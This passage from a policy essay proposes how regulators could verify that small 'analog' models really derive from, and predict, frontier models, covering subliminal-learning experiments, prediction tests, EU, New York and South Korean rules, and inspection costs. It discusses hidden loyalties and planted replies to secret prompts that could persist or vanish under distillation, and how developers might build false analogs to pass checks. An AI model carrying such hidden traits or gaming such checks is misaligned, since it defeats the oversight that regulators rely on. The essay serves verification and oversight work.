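4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained only on numbers from a teacher that likes cats often names cats as its favourite animal. They saw this with several OpenAI models and with Qwen2.5 7B. Their explanation is that when teacher and student begin with the same weights, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, which can also transfer unrelated traits. They found no transfer between models that began from independent random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related account, in which the link between liking cats and choosing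 certain numbers depends on a network's internal structure, so a student with a different structure would not connect those numbers with cats.

Tang, Anand and Paulo have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They trained many students on number lists and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The last column gives these students' median gain over a matched control.

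| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |

Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities than from its number lists. It appeared in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some from different families. But much of it seems to have passed through the probabilities of the animals' names. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the training loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. The 160-million model also learned little from larger Pythia teachers of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and an analog has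 to learn from a larger model.

The effect may be fragile even between identical models. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of a small added set, but Tang and colleagues saw it under full fine-tuning in Pythia. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of replies with the prompt used in training and 13% without a prompt, compared with 9% before training.

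An analog trained from scratch by distilling on text will learn the behaviour the text shows, but probably much less of the source's other behaviour. For example, if the source favours some company only on rare prompts, distillation could lose that hidden loyalty, just as it can lose a planted reply to a secret prompt. Finding no hidden loyalty in the analog would then be weak evidence that the source has none. A pruned analog should be more informative, since it keeps some of the source's weights. Distilling on probabilities instead of text might also help. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, so it is uncertain how far they apply to hidden loyalties.

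The choice of distillation data also matters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a study in which a preference passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. If a laboratory distilled on a narrow set of prompts, the small model could satisfy the provenance claim but lack most of the source model's character.

### Testing predictions on the source model

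A regulator could measure directly how much an analog reveals about its source. Outside researchers would use the analog to predict what the source will do, and an inspector with access to the source would check:

1. The laboratory lodges hashes of both models.
2. Researchers study the analog and write down each prediction, with the prompts, the measurement and the range of results that would count as correct.
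3. They make a second set of predictions from an unrelated public model of about the analog's size.
4. They lodge a commitment to both sets, and keep the prompts from the laboratory.
5. The inspector runs every test on the lodged source model, using the system prompt and settings that customers get, and reports all the results.

The unrelated model is a control, because many predictions are easy. For example, almost any chatbot will refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Suppose researchers make 40 predictions about whether a change to the prompt will raise or lower harmful compliance. The analog gets 32 right and the unrelated model gets 28. They disagree on 12, and the analog is right on 8 of those. If neither model were the better guide, the analog would be right on at least 8 of the 12 about 19% of the time. With 400 predictions in the same proportions, that probability would fall to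 about 0.02%.

The laboratory wants the predictions to succeed, so it should not choose them. Researchers who have built their work on the analog may also prefer predictions that are likely to succeed. The inspector could collect many predictions from several groups and sample them at random, giving extra weight to those on which the analog and the unrelated model disagree.

To test an intervention, the inspector would fit the translation between the two models on separate text, including the tokens that mark turns in a chat. The inspector would then compare the effects of the translated vector, the source's own vector and a random vector of the same length. Suppose the source gives sycophantic answers 60% of the time, and its own vector lowers this to 30%, the translated one to 36% and the random one to 58%. The translated vector then achieves 24 points of the 30-point reduction from the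 source's own vector, while the random one achieves 2. The inspector should also check that the model keeps its other abilities, since a count of shorter replies would not reveal the loss on competition problems in Vitenko's experiment.

Predictions that the source lacks a trait are harder to check, because the inspector can't try every prompt. The laboratory could instead train a harmless secret trait into a copy of the source that it never deploys, then distil a second analog from that copy by the same recipe. Researchers would receive both analogs without knowing which was which, and try to find the trait. If they failed, a finding that the real analog lacks a trait would deserve little trust, at least for traits of that kind.

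When a prediction fails, the inspector could repeat the test on any mid-sized models the laboratory has, to find the size at which the finding stops holding. The inspector should keep results separate by type, because an analog that predicts refusals well may be useless for predicting how an agent behaves with tools. Some correct predictions will be working attacks on a model that millions of people use, so the inspector could publish the score at once and hold back the prompts until the laboratory has fixed the weakness.

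## How a regulator could combine the checks

Most of these checks depend on files that only the laboratory holds, so a regulator needs legal powers to obtain them. The rules that the European Union, New York and South Korea have adopted each deal with part of the problem, though none requires analog models. The EU lets companies do less for a model that resembles one they have already assessed. New York passed a law covering some distilled models but removed that clause before it took effect. South Korea's government had to decide whether companies had trained their own models.

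### The EU's test for a model that resembles another

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Appendix 2 of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company compares the two models separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

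The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company also needs enough visibility into its architecture, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code takes for granted when the company developed the model itself. Another model then qualifies if

- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question
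- it scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluations for that risk, and the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the usual six-monthly update of its risk report. In return, the company has to justify the comparison in writing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

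Appendix 2 does not require one model to descend from the other. The reference model can belong to another company, as long as the company making the comparison has its weights and everything else a full assessment would need. That suits the Code's purpose of avoiding repeated safety work. But a model could pass this test and be useless as an analog, because the benchmark condition only limits how high the small model can score. A small model that scores 40% where the reference model scores 90% meets it easily. A fidelity test would have to reject a model that scores too far above or below the reference model.

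An analog law could copy the Code's rule that, in comparisons like this, "model" means a single version. That rule prevents a company from comparing one version and claiming the result for a whole product line.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies are responsible for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its information requests, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether a company complies with the Act when documents are not enough,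 or to investigate systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows an evaluation to include access to weights, source code and the machines that host the model, as well as every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. This would be valuable for an analog check, because a laboratory could otherwise learn the inspector's private questions from its own logs.

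These powers would cover most checks on finished models, but the AI Office can use them only for the purposes of the Act. The Act doesn't require an analog, and an analog would usually fall below the threshold for the strictest duties, which apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of that. The source model would be covered, and the Code calls for a description of how such a model was developed and how it differs from the company's other models. A question about distillation could therefore come up when the AI Office supervises the source model, but the law doesn't directly require anyone to prove where a small model came from.

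The evidence may also be gone by the time an inspector asks for it. The Code requires companies to keep descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards for ten years, but its list doesn't include checkpoints, data order or random seeds, so an analogous law would have to add them.

### New York dropped distilled models

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 did cover some distilled models. It defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one distilled from such a model at a computing cost above $5 million (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). That definition would still have missed a typical analog, because the analog proposal's budget is about $93,000.

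The distillation clause never took effect. Hochul signed an amended Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that it removed both the clause and a yearly independent audit. The text published by the New York State Senate now defines a frontier model only by the computing power used to train it. This includes computing power used to modify an existing model later, so a regulator could perhaps argue that a pruned copy of a frontier model still counts. A student model distilled into fresh weights would count only if its own training passed 10²⁶ operations. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

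The Act also bans some false statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or compliance with the developer's published safety framework. A false claim that a small model came from a flagship would break this rule only if it formed part of such a statement. A laboratory that made this false claim might break the rule by citing research on its analog as evidence that its flagship was safe.

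### South Korea's search for models built from scratch

South Korea's government has had to rule on the origin of particular models. Its sovereign-AI programme gives selected companies computing power and other support to build national models. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the science ministry required a domestic model that the company had developed itself, from design to pre-training, not a fine-tuned foreign model. Unlike an analog developer, which claims a link to another model, each company therefore wanted the reviewers to find none.

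On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyeon, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale signals inside the network.

Upstage held a public session the next day for about 70 people from industry and government, with about 2,000 more watching online. Digital Today reports that its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints and made three main arguments:

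- LayerNorm parameters make up only about 0.0004% of the model, and are naturally similar in unrelated models.
- Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 entries, of which it shares about 80,000, or 41%, with the other model. Related vocabularies usually overlap by more than 70%.
- A copyright notice in the published code came from reusing open-source code to run the model, which the licence allows.

Kim was right about the similarity measure. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and LayerNorm parameters are often positive numbers of similar size. The lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 although their entries rise and fall differently. But Kim went too far in concluding from the small share of LayerNorm parameters that the other 99.9996% were completely different. Only comparing those weights could show that. As in the dispute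 over Pangu and Qwen, pairing the hidden units of the two models would have been far more informative than a summary statistic.

Ko apologised on 3 January, saying he had thought it right to alert the public quickly before checking further. The minister welcomed the exchange as healthy. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that people in the industry called for a scientific, transparent verification system.

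The ministry announced its decisions on 15 January. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced to the next round, while Naver Cloud and NC AI did not. NC AI fell short on benchmarks, and Naver Cloud passed them but had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. In the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said that a company had to initialise its model's weights and then train them itself. Naver had used existing encoder weights and kept them frozen. The ministry found that Upstage and SK Telecom had met the requirement, and treated complaints about how they cited other work as a matter of ethics.

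The evidence against Naver came from its own technical report, where it disclosed that it had used the outside weights. A review that relies on such reports can punish companies for being candid and miss those that omit the same information. Comparing the weights would have revealed an exact frozen copy whether or not the company disclosed it.

Naver also told the ministry, after the evaluation had finished, that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. The ministry promised more specific standards, with scores that depended on how much of the training a company had done itself. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argued that this was the wrong test, because independence depends on the right and ability to modify and run a model. An analog law would face similar disputes unless it defined its terms first. For example, Mistral's Ministral 3 models contain a frozen image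 encoder from their parent, so the law would have to specify whether a copied component counts towards derivation.

Money Today (2026) reported that in the second round, in August 2026, the start-up Motif received high marks for technical independence and the best score on a major benchmark, but did poorly on usability. The ministry added up points for benchmarks, expert opinion and users' ratings, and Motif was narrowly eliminated. Adding points makes sense for choosing a winner, but a regulator checking an analog shouldn't let a high score for resemblance make up for missing evidence of distillation.

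### An inspection in order

An analog inspection has to begin before the laboratory distils its model, while the regulator can still mark the training text and collect the hashes. The costs below use the analog proposal's implied price of $12.29 per GPU-hour and leave out inspectors' time.

| Stage | Claim | Check | Access needed | Extra cost | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The source is the deployed flagship | Match the lodged file to replies bought from the public service | Source weights and a customer account | Under $1 for the replies | Neighbouring versions may look alike |
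| Before training | The student starts from the declared baseline | Lodge its hash and compare its weights with public models | Baseline weights | Small | It may descend from a private model |
| Before training | Architecture, size and data match the law's definition | Compare configurations and lists of document hashes | Records of both models | Small | The source's old records may be incomplete |
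| During distillation | The source wrote the training text | Mark the text with the regulator's key and replay a sample | Source model on a trusted machine | About $6,000 if secure hardware makes the work 50% slower | The student may not have used all of it |
| During distillation | The student trained on it for the stated time | Repeat 44 of 1,000 segments, chosen at random | Data, settings and checkpoints | About $540 | Small false sections may escape |
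| At release | The published file came from this run | Match its hash to the last checkpoint and look for the mark | Released weights and the run's records | Small | Any error in the earlier links remains |
| At release | The analog resembles its source | Put private questions to both models and to control students | Both models on a trusted machine | $12,290 per control student | The questions cover only some behaviour |
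| Afterwards | Research on the analog applies to the source | Test predictions that outside researchers lodged in advance | Source model with customers' settings | Mostly researchers' time | The analog may lack some of the source's traits |

With two control students, the computing costs about $31,000, a third of the price of the analog. The regulator could save money by doing the cheap checks first. For instance, if the baseline turns out to be another company's finished model, there is no point in paying for control students until the laboratory has explained it.

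The checks in the first six rows concern provenance, and all six must pass to prove the claim. The last two concern fidelity. A regulator should report provenance and fidelity separately, because an analog with proven provenance can still be a poor guide to its source. The regulator also needs three verdicts for each claim (confirmed, contradicted and not established), because a laboratory that has lost its checkpoints may be unable to prove a true claim.

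The EU's current powers fit the later stages better than the earlier ones. Inspectors could obtain both models and query them in private, but no rule requires a laboratory to register a distillation run before it starts. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest a first year of voluntary releases before the duty becomes binding. Regulators could use that year to test the earlier stages with willing laboratories.

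### What a pass adds

The less often false claims pass a check, the more a pass should raise the regulator's confidence. Suppose 1,000 laboratories make claims about their analogs, 900 of the claims are true, and true claims pass 95% of the time. Then 855 true claims pass. If false claims pass 20% of the time, 20 of the 100 false claims also pass. Of the 875 claims that pass, 855 are true, so a pass raises the regulator's confidence in a claim from 90% to 97.7%.

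Now suppose that the developers of false analogs know the check and build their models to pass it 80% of the time. Of the 935 passes, 80 are then false, so a pass is much weaker evidence than before and raises confidence only to 91.4%.

The general rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}$$

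The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. It is 4.75 in the first case and about 1.19 in the second, and a value of 1 would mean that the check provided no evidence. The p-values in earlier sections can't be used for this fraction, because they describe unrelated models that nobody built to pass the check.

The starting figure of 90% is an assumption. If half of all claims were true, a pass would raise confidence to 82.6% in the first case and 54.3% in the second. Regulators could estimate the false-pass rate more reliably than they could estimate the starting figure. During the trial year, they could pay independent engineers to build false analogs and count how many pass.

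Honest laboratories can also fail the check. In the first case, 45 true claims and 80 false ones fail, so most of the claims that fail are false. In the second, 45 true claims and 20 false ones fail, so if a regulator fined every laboratory that failed, 69% of those fined would be honest.

### Why similar checks add little

Adding a second check makes up for a weak first one very well if the two are independent and equally good. In the first case, about 812 true claims and 4 false ones would pass both checks, so a regulator could be 99.5% confident in a claim that passed.

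But checks that share a weakness are not independent. Likelihood tests, tests of grammatical habits and watermarks in training text all detect signs that the student learned from the source's text. If a developer briefly trained another company's model on that text, the model might pass all three. Suppose 80% of falsely claimed models pass the first check this way and then pass the second as often as genuine analogs do. Passing the second check would leave confidence at 91.4%, as would passing any further checks of the same kind.

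A check with a different weakness helps much more. Comparing the released model with public models can expose an undeclared parent, and brief training on the source's text does little to hide inherited weights. If 20% of the remaining false claims and 95% of the true ones pass this comparison, confidence in a claim that passes rises from 91.4% to 98.1%.

Other groups of checks also share weaknesses. Repeated training segments, cryptographic proofs and attestations can all succeed on a run that began from the wrong baseline. Replaying replies and questioning the source model both require the right source file, and only the comparison with the public service can establish which file that is. A regulator could list the ways a claim might be false and choose checks so that at least one would catch each of them.

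Every added check also gives honest laboratories another chance to fail. If true claims pass each of five independent checks 95% of the time, only 77% pass all five. The regulator therefore needs rules, fixed in advance, for repeating a failed check and hearing the laboratory's explanation.

### Trade secrets

Upadhyay and colleagues promise secrecy that covers training infrastructure and proprietary optimisers, but an inspector would need to see much of this. The details can still be kept from the public and competitors, as long as the source model stays on a trusted machine and only results leave it.

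The EU's rules offer a model for handling the documents. Independent experts must keep what they learn confidential and have suitable security. Before appointing them, the Commission considers whether they have had contracts with the company, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. New York lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

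Even with confidentiality rules, someone could steal the weights, and according to the Code, deeper access for evaluators can put a model's security at risk. This is a good reason to limit access to what each check needs. For example, a regulator can test a small model for undeclared public parents without the source model or any other confidential information.

Companies may accept more disclosure when they have something to gain. Upstage showed its training records to an audience that included people from its industry because its place in a national programme was at stake. A private inspection would have disclosed less, and a neutral inspector could have chosen which records to examine.

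### People to carry out the inspections

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under its strictest duties. Suppose ten of them each release four analogs a year, and each inspection takes five people 20 working days, the minimum described in the Code as appropriate for most evaluations. The inspections would then take 4,000 working days a year, the work of about 18 full-time inspectors.

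The total looks manageable, but few people have the necessary skills. The same experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and urged it to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with much higher pay and faster hiring. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, May 2026) describes the unit as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. It cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

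Inspecting analogs would take these people's time away from more urgent risks. A regulator short of staff could run the checks that need little staff time on every analog and choose a few analogs at random for the full inspection. Laboratories would still have to keep complete records, since none would know in advance whether its analog would be chosen.

### Penalties and insiders

A fine deters only if it is large compared with what a laboratory gains by cheating. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If inspectors catch one false claim in five, a first false claim would cost at most $200,000 on average, which is little to a company that believes a faithful analog would give away its best model. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum is €300 million, or an average of €60 million at the same detection rate.

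Upadhyay and colleagues also propose suspending a laboratory's future releases and publishing notices of non-compliance. South Korea's sanction was exclusion from a programme, but the ministry soon let eliminated companies apply again with a clean record. Naver Cloud declined to reapply. The Korea Times (2026) reported in September that a consortium led by Naver Cloud had won another government project, to build a cybersecurity model.

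Because honest laboratories can fail statistical tests, the heaviest penalties should apply to conduct that is easier to prove, such as lying to an inspector, swapping a lodged file or deleting records. The law would need to specify how long laboratories must keep those records. The EU can generally fine a company up to five years after a violation, or later if an investigation restarts that period, so five years would be a sensible minimum for checkpoints.

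An employee who worked on the model may know that its declared baseline is false. Whistleblowers can therefore add something that another statistical test can't, since training a model to pass a test doesn't change what employees know. Current protections fit this situation badly. New York's amended Act no longer has a dedicated section on retaliation. According to Cooley, California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law, but a false claim about an analog may not count as either. The EU Code lists not retaliating as one example of a healthy culture, but only for information about systemic risks.

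The experts behind the Code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for anonymous reports. An analogous law could extend such a channel to false statements about a model's origin. The channel could also take complaints from competitors, who might otherwise make them publicly, as Ko did. The regulator could then compare the weights before a company had to defend itself in public.
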